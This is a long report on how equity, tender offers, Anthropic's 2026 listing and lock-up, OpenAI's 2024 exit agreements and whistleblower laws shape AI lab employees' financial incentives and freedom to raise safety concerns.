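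Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was preparing a share sale for employees alongside a new funding round. The company then raised $30 billion, which brought its valuation to $380 billion. Employees could sell at the $350 billion valuation, which was the same price per share that investors in the round paid.

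Anthropic's eligibility rule was more generous than OpenAI's. Current and former staff qualified after one year with the company, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Outside investors were ready to buy between $5 billion and $6 billion of stock, and the final size of the sale depended on how much employees chose to sell.

They sold less than the buyers wanted. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, suggests that some employees expected to do better by waiting for the listing. The Information's total of $14 billion roughly limits how much they can have sold. Subtracting the $9 billion or more that went to OpenAI's staff leaves at most $5 billion, which also includes Anthropic's 2025 buyback and any sales by investors.

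Employees who kept their shares did well. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. The share price had risen to about 2.4 times the tender price if that valuation excludes the new money, or about 2.2 times if it includes it. An employee who sold $1 million of stock in the tender offer therefore gave up at least $1.2 million in further gains within a few months, again ignoring any other new shares. At the November listing, the valuation was $1.5 trillion.

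Augment's *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* argues that the tender price was too low even at the time. It cites a Bloomberg report, published within weeks of the sale, that other investors had offered to buy at an $800 billion valuation, and later trades on a private marketplace that implied more than $1 trillion. Augment runs a marketplace for private-company shares, so it has an interest in showing that employees would do better with more buyers. Anthropic had also agreed to the $350 billion valuation in February, and its business was growing so fast that the price could have been fair then and far too low by April. Prices on small marketplaces can also mislead, because a few eager buyers compete for very few shares. Even so, the case shows that employees give up the chance of a higher price when their employer chooses both the buyers and the price.

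Staff had also sold less than allowed in OpenAI's October 2025 sale, about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion maximum. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that this could reflect employees' confidence in the business, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025) describes the same interpretation among staff. That is plausible, but the $30 million limit also stopped some people from selling more, and an employee who expects another sale within a year may prefer to spread out her tax bill.

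If confidence is the main reason employees kept shares they could have sold, the worry about bias is more serious. Employees had a chance to make their wealth less dependent on one AI company, and many sold only some of the shares they could have, or none. An Anthropic employee who turned down the tender offer because she expected a higher price at the listing stood to gain or lose more from that listing than a colleague who sold.

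### What a sale does to a seller's incentives

A tender offer can weaken an employee's financial tie to her company by replacing some of her stock with cash. An OpenAI employee with $12 million of vested stock and $6 million of unvested stock in October 2025 would have lost $9 million if the share price had halved. If she had first sold $8.3 million of stock, the average for sellers below the limit, she would have had $9.7 million left, and the same fall would have cost her $4.85 million.

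The cash also makes it easier to quit or to risk being fired. If she pays 35% of the $8.3 million in tax, she keeps about $5.4 million. She could then spend 4% of that, about $216,000, each year, which is enough to take a job at a university or a safety nonprofit without worrying much about the salary. She could also oppose a product launch with less fear for her career.

But she would still forfeit the $6 million of unvested stock if she left. The sale makes her less dependent on that money, though someone who has $5.4 million in the bank and wants more will have the same financial incentive to stay as before.

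The cap weakens the first effect for the largest holders. A person with $300 million of stock who sells $30 million reduces her exposure by a tenth, though she can afford to leave. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that he owned shares worth roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder. A sale at the $30 million limit would be a thousandth of that. The people with the most influence over a company's decisions often have the largest stakes, so a capped sale reduces their exposure by the smallest proportion.

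Companies hold these sales partly to retain employees. According to Ghaffary, the October 2025 sale could help OpenAI's staff turn down Meta's very large job offers. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, told The Information that OpenAI employees had held fully vested stock for some time, which puts pressure on a company to let them sell. Employees who cannot sell may leave for a company whose shares trade publicly, and they have less reason to leave once they have sold some of their stock.

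The prospect of another sale gives her a reason to stay, particularly if more of her stock will have vested by then or passed the two-year mark. OpenAI's rule in 2024 that current employees could sell before former ones strengthened that reason. She also benefits from a higher price, since each 10% rise before the sale adds $100,000 to every $1 million of stock she plans to sell. Because companies usually take the tender price from a funding round, staff who expect to sell have an interest in how investors see the company during that round. A damaging safety incident or a delayed release at that time could lower the price or hold up the sale.

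Regular sales can also make employees less impatient for a public listing, which gives a company more freedom to stay private. Ken Smythe, whose firm Next Round Capital deals in private shares, told The Information that tender offers are "just a release valve for liquidity" and do not remove the incentive to list. Employees who hold far more stock than they can sell in a tender offer still need a public market for the rest, and the companies need one to raise money for computing power.

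## Going public, lock-ups and employee share sales

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Before then, employees who wanted to sell mostly had to wait for the company to arrange a sale at a price it had already agreed. Now anyone with a brokerage account can buy the stock, and its price changes throughout the trading day. Most holders still cannot sell freely, because lock-up agreements cover the bulk of their shares for part of the first year.

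### The offering and the price since

In an initial public offering (IPO), investment banks find investors to buy a block of shares at a fixed price before trading starts. According to the closing announcement from Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another 313 million shares privately at the same price. The two sales together raised about $119.5 billion.

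Nearly all of that went to the company. Existing holders sold about 24 million shares in the offering, for roughly $2 billion. By contrast, no existing holders sold in the same year's IPOs of SpaceX or the chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

The first trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Five days later, the stock was below $83. The later prices in the table come from *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) and *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, 2026).

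| Date | Price | Point in trading | Value of 10,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 18 | $83.00 | Offer price | $830,000 |
| November 19 | $111.50 | First trade | $1,115,000 |
| November 20 | $88.30 | Close | $883,000 |
| November 24 | $75.61 | Day's low | $756,100 |
| November 24 | $81.91 | Close | $819,100 |
| December 4 | $124.17 | Record high, soon after the open | $1,241,700 |
| December 4 | $114.44 | 9:47 a.m. in New York | $1,144,400 |

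The last price was 5.45% below the previous day's close, so that close was about $121. Some of these moves had little to do with Anthropic's own actions. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) describes a broad fall in AI stocks on December 4, which worsened after a report that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets. Nvidia fell 8.1% that day.

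Professional investors also disagree widely about what Anthropic is worth. The research firm New Constructs argued in October that the company might be worth as little as $144 billion, Constantin reports. On the first day of trading, analysts at Needham set a price target of $150 a share, almost twice the offer price.

### Why published valuations differ

At the offer price of $83, the Anthropic shares in existence after the offering were worth $1.1 trillion, well below the $1.5 trillion valuation in news reports. There were about 7.73 billion shares of Class A stock, which the public can buy, and 5.64 billion of Class N, which has no vote and belongs mainly to business partners.

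A valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares. So does the figure of just over $2 trillion that reporters gave for the first trade. The larger count evidently includes claims that have yet to become shares:

| What is counted | Number of shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding shares | 13.4 billion | $1.1 trillion |
| Outstanding shares, staff options and RSUs | 16.2 billion | $1.3 trillion |
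| Count implied by news reports | About 18 billion | $1.5 trillion |

The remaining gap of almost 2 billion shares probably comes largely from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for stock.

The smaller count includes only current shareholders. The larger count better predicts how ownership will eventually be divided, because an option to buy an $83 share for $0.52 is almost certain to become a share. It still slightly overstates the total, because some staff will leave before their restricted stock units (RSUs) vest. An employee with 10,000 shares has $830,000 of stock under either count.

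Staff who turned down the tender offer in early 2026 had gained even more by the time of the listing. Stock worth $1 million in the tender offer was worth about $3.4 million at $83 a share, if the $1.5 trillion valuation includes the money raised at the listing and Anthropic issued new shares only at the listing and in its May funding round.

### What the staff's awards are worth

The widely quoted figure of $232.5 billion for Anthropic's employee equity is the offer price multiplied by the number of shares under option and in RSUs. Employees must pay an average of $2.91 for each share under option, which reduces the total by about $5 billion.

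| Award | Shares | Gross value at $83 | Cost to exercise | Value after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 1.774 billion | $147.3 billion | $5.2 billion | $142.1 billion |
| RSUs | 1.027 billion | $85.2 billion | $0 | $85.2 billion |
| Total | 2.801 billion | $232.5 billion | $5.2 billion | $227.3 billion |

Dividing the gross total by Anthropic's 5,300 employees gives $43.9 million each, but EconoTimes warns that this average does not describe anyone's holding. It includes unearned RSUs and former employees' options, and leaves out tax and any shares that staff own outright.

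The average would be misleading even without those problems, because early staff hold much more than recent recruits. The 14 million options that Anthropic's finance chief received in 2024 were worth as much at the listing as 26 average employee awards. Anthropic has not published how the awards are divided among its staff, but if a tenth of the staff held 70% of the total value, those 530 people would have an average of about $307 million each and the other 4,770 would average less than $15 million, compared with $43.9 million across all staff.

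The total value of these awards also changes with the share price, which rose by $48.56 between its low on November 24 and its high on December 4. That increase added $136 billion to the total, or almost $26 million per employee.

### A lock-up in stages

A lock-up is an agreement not to sell shares for a set time after a company goes public. The banks that run an offering ask for one because a rush of sales by insiders would push down the price of stock they have just sold to their clients. A traditional lock-up lasts about 180 days and ends all at once. Anthropic's ends in stages, on a schedule that MarketWatch takes from the prospectus:

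| Date | Shares released |
|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| December 15 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19 | 353 million |
| February 2 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | 1.7 billion |
| Roughly every two weeks after each later earnings report | The rest, over about a year |

The first release covered current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors, but not the founders. Staff could sell 10% of their shares that day, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The releases from December also cover outside investors, so only part of that stock belongs to staff.

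At the offer price, the 315 million shares were worth $26 billion, almost twice the total from five years of private sales at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. It is unknown how many of those shares staff sold. On the first day, 857 million shares were traded, but investors who had bought in the offering could have made most of those sales.

Anthropic limited each employee's sales to 10% of their stock, while OpenAI's tender offers capped them at $30 million. An employee with $1 billion of stock could sell $100 million under Anthropic's rule but only $30 million under OpenAI's. An employee with $1 million of stock could sell $100,000 under Anthropic's rule, or the full $1 million under OpenAI's if all of it was eligible. Anthropic's rule therefore let its richest employees reduce their exposure to the company's stock by more than OpenAI's would have, and everyone else by less.

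The 10% rule also suggests how much staff own beyond the awards in the $232.5 billion. If 315 million shares were a tenth of the group's holding, the group held about 3.15 billion shares. This is more than all the outstanding options and RSUs combined, even though none of those RSUs had vested.

Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, warned on November 20 that the releases could hold down the price for a year. By February 2, the releases will have made about 1.6 billion more shares available for sale, compared with the 1.127 billion sold in the offering. New demand will absorb some of these shares. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on December 21, and funds that track the index may have to buy roughly $6 billion of its stock, according to estimates in Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). At $121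 a share, that is about 50 million shares, a sixth of the number that the December 15 release alone could make available. Kramer also points out that holders may never sell. The price rose by more than a third in the two weeks after his warning.

Under a traditional lock-up, an employee has a strong interest in the share price on the day the lock-up ends, and so in avoiding bad news just beforehand. Staged releases weaken her interest in the price on any single day, but that interest lasts for most of a year.

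### Inside knowledge and preset trading plans

US law forbids employees from trading on important information that their company has not made public. At most listed companies, few people outside management and finance regularly have such information. But at an AI lab, much of the technical staff may know that an unreleased model is unexpectedly good, or that it has failed a safety test and will be late.

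Suppose an engineer with 10,000 shares learns of such a delay when the price is $121, and the price drops 20% once the public hears about it. Selling before the news came out would save her $242,000, but it would be a crime.

Companies usually let staff trade only during certain windows. A window typically opens a day or two after an earnings report, when outside investors have fresh information, and closes before the next quarter ends. Employees who know something important that isn't public have to wait even when the window is open. Anthropic's later lock-up releases follow earnings reports and so fit this pattern, but the January and early February dates fall when many companies do not allow staff to trade.

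A preset trading plan lets an employee sell at such times. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, she signs a written plan while she has no inside information. The plan fixes how many shares to sell, when and at what price, or sets a formula for deciding them. Her broker carries it out, and she has a defence against an insider trading charge even if she has since learned something important. Ordinary employees must wait 30 days between signing a plan and the first sale, while directors and officers must wait at least 90.

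The Standard reports that Anthropic considered requiring rank-and-file staff to sell shares only through such plans. The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public* apparently covers the same idea. The requirement would have broken with custom, because mostly executives use these plans, and they do so by choice. It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted it. If it had applied to sales on the first day of trading, staff would have had to sign their plans by about October 20, almost a week before the company published its prospectus.

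Preset plans could also help with safety. A researcher who documents a serious flaw in a model may prevent herself and her colleagues from selling shares until the company fixes or discloses the flaw. If she was counting on a sale to buy a house, she has a reason to avoid looking closely or putting her doubts in writing. With a plan in place, the sale goes ahead whatever she finds. She would still gain if bad news came out after the sale rather than before, so a plan does not remove every reason to delay disclosure.

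### SpaceX's lock-up and OpenAI's wait

Researchers at xAI who received SpaceX stock in the merger had to wait longer to sell than Anthropic's staff. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at $135 a share and closed its first day up 19%, at about $161. The first lock-up release came in August. By July 23, the price had fallen to $118.24, according to The Information, more than a quarter below its first-day close, and anyone subject to the lock-up had been unable to sell.

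The August release more than doubled the number of SpaceX shares that investors could trade. Another 12.9 billion shares are due to be released in stages by mid-2027, about 20 times the number SpaceX sold in its $86 billion offering.

OpenAI was still private at the start of December, so its staff had no public market for their shares. According to AllMind, the company announced on June 8 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC, but it had not settled on a date for going public and warned that "it may be a while".

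A confidential submission lets a company go through the SEC's review before competitors and customers see its accounts. The company must publish the prospectus at least 15 days before it starts to market the shares. Anthropic announced its confidential submission a week before OpenAI did, published its prospectus on October 26 and was trading 24 days later. OpenAI could therefore list quickly once it decides to, though the fall in AI stocks on December 4 and the report of missed revenue targets make listing now less attractive.

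### Whether a daily price adds to short-term pressure

Unlike a private lab, Anthropic can no longer have a bad quarter without most people knowing. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 became a loss of $567 million in the third, after it spent $5 billion on short-term computing power, according to an amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and Dina notes that some investors were already worried about growth on the first day of trading.

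A safety measure that delays a product would show up in the same figures. Suppose it delays all of Anthropic's future profits by one month and changes nothing else. An investor who discounts future profits at 10% a year should then value the company about 0.8% lower, a loss of $12 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. An employee with $10 million of stock would lose $80,000. Anthropic's share price fell by several times 0.8% in the first 17 minutes of trading on December 4.

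Investors may take a delay as a sign of something worse, such as a rival pulling ahead. They often cannot tell a careful company from a struggling one, because both release their products late. If the delay makes the share price fall 10%, an employee with $10 million in shares loses $1 million and can see the loss that day. Before the listing, she might not have seen any effect until the next funding round, by which time the company could have released the product and recovered.

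A low share price would also hurt Anthropic itself, because it may need to sell more stock. The company has committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, according to EconoTimes. It would have about $250 billion from the proceeds of the listing and the $131 billion that Mowshowitz says it had on hand. Revenue will pay for much of the rest, but any shortfall would have to come from lenders or shareholders. To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue about 600 million shares at $83, but only about 410 million at $121. Its managers would therefore have a reason to care about the price even if they owned no stock.

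Anthropic's founders hold just over half of ordinary shareholders' votes, so outsiders cannot easily force the company to change course when the share price falls. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its stated mission against shareholders' financial interests.

People who see the listing as good for safety point first to disclosure. A listed company has to publish accounts every quarter and report certain major events within days, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A lab that hides a serious safety problem while telling the public that its models are safe therefore takes a legal risk. Disclosure can also make it easier for a company to be cautious. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and reduce revenue growth. It also disclosed that safeguards against model theft had delayed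 the training of a frontier model by more than a month. Investors still paid more than the $70 to $78 that the company had first proposed.

That is only weak evidence that the market tolerates caution, because buyers learned of the delay after it was over, when they could see how fast the company had grown anyway. Mowshowitz also thinks that the first version of the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to make the company sound normal. If he is right, the need to appeal to investors influenced how Anthropic described its safety policy before its stock had started trading. The rules also don't require a company to publish every worrying test result, and the threat of lawsuits can discourage staff from recording their concerns.

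The second advantage of a listing is that it lets people leave. Once the lock-up ends, an employee can sell all her vested shares and put the money into an index fund, so that only her unvested stock depends on the company's success. Her employer no longer decides whether there will be a sale or who can take part, so she has less reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Because the shares trade regularly, a patient seller also has less at stake in any one week than she would in the weeks before a tender offer.

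This benefit comes late, because Anthropic is releasing most of the locked-up shares only after its annual results. Until then, employees can see the share price every day but can sell only a small part of what they own. The benefit also depends on them choosing to sell, and many did not sell in past tender offers.

Selling shares is most awkward for a company's most powerful people. Directors and senior officers of a listed US company must report their trades publicly, usually within two business days, while ordinary staff can sell privately. If a chief executive sold half her shares to make her judgement more independent, many investors would assume she had lost confidence in the company.

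## Conditions on leaving and on speaking

An employee who leaves an AI company usually keeps her vested equity, but her contract may let the company cancel it, buy it back or stop her from selling it. If the company can use those powers against critics, she may have to stay silent to keep or sell her equity. OpenAI imposed such terms on departing staff until May 2024, when it dropped them after press reports.

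### How a former employer keeps control of equity

The table shows what different contract terms could cost the engineer with 10,000 options at an exercise price of $3 when a share is worth $30. The figures for the repurchase, cancellation and exclusion terms apply if she has exercised her options and owns 10,000 shares.

| Term | When it applies | What she could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeiture of unvested equity | She leaves or loses her job | $135,000 of gains if she goes after two of the four years |
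| Exercise deadline | She has not exercised within a set time, often 90 days | $270,000 of gains, unless she can find $138,000 for the shares and the tax |
| Repurchase | The company decides to buy her shares at market value | Any later rise in the price |
| Cancellation | She refuses or breaks a condition | $300,000 of shares |
| Exclusion from tender offers | The company leaves her out of a sale | The chance to sell, perhaps until a listing |

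Forfeiture and exercise deadlines are common, and they apply regardless of what a departing employee says about the company. They can still discourage current staff from criticizing the company, because an employee who is fired for criticism stops vesting. A company can also extend an exercise deadline in return for a promise, and an engineer who cannot raise $138,000 in 90 days has good reason to agree in order to get more time.

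A repurchase can cost a former employee a lot of money even at a fair price. If OpenAI had bought back her units at its February 2024 valuation of $86 billion, she would have missed most of what they were worth two years later.

Companies often ask departing staff to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. In return, they normally pay severance that the employee would not otherwise get. Some releases add a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Defamation law already lets a company sue over false and damaging statements of fact, so the clause mainly helps it stop true statements and opinions.

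### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set some of the rules for OpenAI's profit participation units. It was a contract for the company that held the units, and Sam Altman signed it as OpenAI's chief executive on April 10, 2023. A departing employee lost her unvested units, and her vested units would fall to zero unless she signed a general release of claims within 60 days.

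The contract called only for a release of claims, but it let OpenAI decide on the wording, within a few limits. OpenAI used that freedom to ask for much more than a promise not to sue. Under the release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff, an employee agreed:

- to make no disparaging or derogatory statement to any third party in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", with no end date and no exception for true statements;
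- to keep the agreement secret from everyone except close family and her lawyer, tax adviser and accountant;
- not to disclose proprietary information, a category that included OpenAI's policies, staffing and "philosophies", without written consent from its chief operating officer;
- to give back her equity if OpenAI established that she had broken the agreement.

In return, she kept the units she had already earned and received nothing else.

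The secrecy clause made the agreement more effective. Kelsey Piper, the journalist who exposed the agreement, pointed out that an employee broke it even by acknowledging it existed. The public therefore could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

OpenAI also gave departing employees little time to sign. The separation letter allowed 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if the employee did not sign it within seven. Vox reported from leaked emails that when one person asked for another week, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity". California law generally gives an employee at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, and seven calendar days just meets that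 minimum. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

Most people signed. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher who left on good terms, wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity", according to The Decoder.

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new documents that no longer threatened to cancel his units but barred him from future tender offers unless he signed. OpenAI had no profits to distribute, so units he couldn't sell would bring him no money for years. Under these terms, the company could truthfully say that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity while still preventing critics from selling theirs.

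The 2023 contract gave OpenAI other ways to put pressure on former staff. The company could buy their units at fair market value at any time. It could also cancel vested units if it removed a holder on certain grounds, including that the holder's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. This power is narrower than Vox reported, since Vox described it as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed, but a company could easily argue that public criticism was materially adverse.

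### What Daniel Kokotajlo gave up

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on AI governance and resigned two years later. He no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence (AI systems generally smarter than humans). He declined to sign the release because he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI.

According to TIME, about $2 million in equity was at stake. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. If both figures are right, the family would have had at most about $350,000 left. The confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined still bound him, so his refusal preserved his freedom to give opinions but not to reveal company secrets. He said afterwards that he did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

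AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, describes Kokotajlo's refusal to sign as risking the loss of nearly $2 million. He probably did not lose the money, because OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested units even if their owners had not signed. But when he made his decision, the terms in the company's documents were that he would lose the units.

### How OpenAI withdrew the terms

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the agreement on May 17, the week two leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety team resigned. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company told Piper that this was a change of policy. The spokesperson, asked whether it was, said only that the statement "reflects reality".

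Altman apologised the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote on X. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said he had not known about it and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

On May 22, Vox published documents that made these explanations harder to believe. Altman's was the only name on the signature page of the 2023 contract, which set out the 60-day condition. Kwon's signature was on the separation letter, which told departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. A chief executive may sign a long contract without reading all of it, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the condition. Kwon's explanation is harder to accept because the letter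 is short and states the condition plainly.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, alleged in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of the exit practices (Fortune, 2025). Markov made the allegation as part of a brief that former employees filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

OpenAI withdrew the main terms on May 23. CNBC (2024) reported that, in a memo to former employees, the company promised not to cancel vested units, whether or not the holder had signed, and not to enforce the non-disparagement clause. It also gave up enforcing promises not to recruit its staff, and it removed non-disparagement from its standard exit documents.

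Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the promise covered only "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI excluded people with mutual agreements, where the company had also promised not to criticise them. The standard release contained no such promise, so these were probably people senior enough to negotiate their own terms. Because of confusion over the secrecy clause, one former employee whom OpenAI had released still felt unable to mention the old agreement in public until the company gave permission.

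It is unclear how much criticism the agreement prevented between 2019 and 2024. OpenAI never cancelled anyone's units, but this is weak evidence that the agreement did little harm, because a company does not have to carry out a threat that persuades nearly everyone to sign.

### Selling after leaving

The May memo did not settle who could sell. According to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024), OpenAI had divided sellers into three groups. Current employees sold first, and former employees typically sold months later. Former employees who had joined competitors could not take part in the official tender offer and had to sell directly to OpenAI or to a buyer it approved.

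In at least two tender offers, OpenAI let current staff sell up to $10 million and former staff up to $2 million. It planned roughly one sale a year, so at an unchanged price, a former employee with $10 million of units would have needed five years to sell what a current colleague could sell at once.

OpenAI said it used separate groups to avoid delaying the sale for current staff, and because it had to give all sellers in the same offer the same information, which had included unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. The information requirement is a plausible reason to keep a rival's employees out of the main sale, but it does not explain why someone who had left for a university could sell only a fifth as much as a current employee.

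The company also said that all eligible former staff had been able to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed. But an equal price is little help to someone excluded from the sale, and OpenAI had told at least one former employee in writing that he would be excluded unless he signed.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual this was. Doug Brayley of the law firm Ropes & Gray told CNBC that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over the resale of their shares. A second lawyer called the treatment of people at competitors "undue pressure". A third saw a possible legal claim under a federal ban on non-compete agreements that was due to take effect that September, but a Texas court struck down the ban in August.

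Former staff also worried about the company's right to buy them out at fair market value. With each grant, they had sent the Internal Revenue Service a form valuing the units at $0, and they feared that OpenAI could use the same figure. A zero value is normal on these forms, because a claim on future profits would pay nothing if the company closed on the day of the grant. OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for $0, but the contract let the company alone decide whether to buy.

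In June 2024, OpenAI set the same sales limit for current and former staff and let people who worked for competitors take part in its stock sales. It also promised never to force anyone to sell at fair market value, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). It kept one advantage for current employees, who would sell first if holders offered more stock than buyers wanted.

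The SoftBank sale that December was an early test of the new policy. Goldman notes that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, a rival, seemed to qualify if they still owned OpenAI stock. OpenAI guaranteed that each former employee could sell at least $2 million of stock, the same amount as the old maximum.

### The right-to-warn letter and the SEC complaint

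*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published on June 4, 2024, asked AI companies to let staff speak about risks. Whistleblower Network News counts 13 signatories, 11 of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo signed the letter.

The letter asks companies not to ban criticism about risks, and not to punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording covers excluding people from a tender offer as well as cancelling their equity. The letter also asks for a culture of open criticism and a way to report concerns anonymously to a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its most contested request was that companies not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

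A company has a legitimate interest in keeping its secrets, and a critic could reveal something that helps a competitor or an attacker. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who backed the letter, responds by separating trade secrets from other confidential information. A description of how to copy a model is a trade secret, but an internal discussion about whether the company followed its safety policy may be confidential without being useful to a competitor. In practice, the two can be hard to tell apart, and an employee would have to judge correctly before speaking.

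According to the letter, ordinary whistleblower laws are not enough because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An employee who believed a company was releasing a dangerous model too early might have had no violation to report.

However, OpenAI's agreements might have been illegal. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. The Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint, then urged the SEC in a July 1 letter to enforce its rules against OpenAI. They accused the company of using employment contracts to stop staff from taking concerns to the public and federal officials, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI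 Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024).

The 2024 release partly supports this accusation. It allowed former staff to give information to any state or federal agency, but made them give up any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. The SEC can pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in a large case, to compensate for the career risk of reporting. Another clause referred only to money "from OpenAI", which would leave SEC awards untouched, but few people with seven days to sign would have been confident of that reading.

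The SEC had already fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, $225,000 in 2023 because its separation agreements had a similar term, which made employees waive whistleblower awards. A fine that small would not deter a company worth tens of billions of dollars, but an SEC order could have made OpenAI change its contracts.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long worked on whistleblower law, took up the complaint. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on August 1 that the agreements might be "stifling" legally protected disclosures to regulators.

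### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms but had not tied them to vested equity. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, said in July 2024 that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US. He acknowledged that this conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company had begun removing the terms in June, shortly after the OpenAI affair. He also said that people who had already signed were free to disclose it, and that Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone who raised safety concerns.

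An employee who refused Anthropic's terms would have lost severance pay she had not yet received, while an OpenAI employee risked losing stock she had earned over several years. But some of Anthropic's old agreements were also unclear about whether signatories could reveal the agreements' existence, so outsiders had as much difficulty interpreting a former employee's silence as they did with OpenAI.

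In October 2024, Anthropic added to its safety policy a commitment that any future non-disparagement clause would let people raise safety concerns and disclose the clause itself. This safeguard is more lasting than a cofounder's statement, although the company can change the policy.

### What the law protects in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. A company that trains a frontier model may not use a contract or policy to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The act also covers reports that the company has broken the act's rules, and it forbids retaliation. Large developers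 must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. It gives employees no new right to talk to journalists or the public. It also applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who finds a problem by chance may have to rely on older laws.

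SB 53 would probably not have banned the most damaging part of OpenAI's 2024 agreement. That agreement already let people talk to government agencies, and its non-disparagement clause mainly prevented public criticism. A former employee who, like Kokotajlo, wanted to be free to criticise the company publicly would still depend mostly on the company's promise.

Senator Chuck Grassley and other senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect workers who report AI dangers or violations of federal law to regulators, Congress or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back, twice her lost pay and other damages, and a contract could not take these rights away. Many AI researchers would lose more in stock than in salary, so how well the bill protected them could depend largely on whether courts counted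 forfeited equity as part of the damages.

The bill had not become law by August 2026, when Whistleblower Network News was still asking readers to petition Congress to pass it. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

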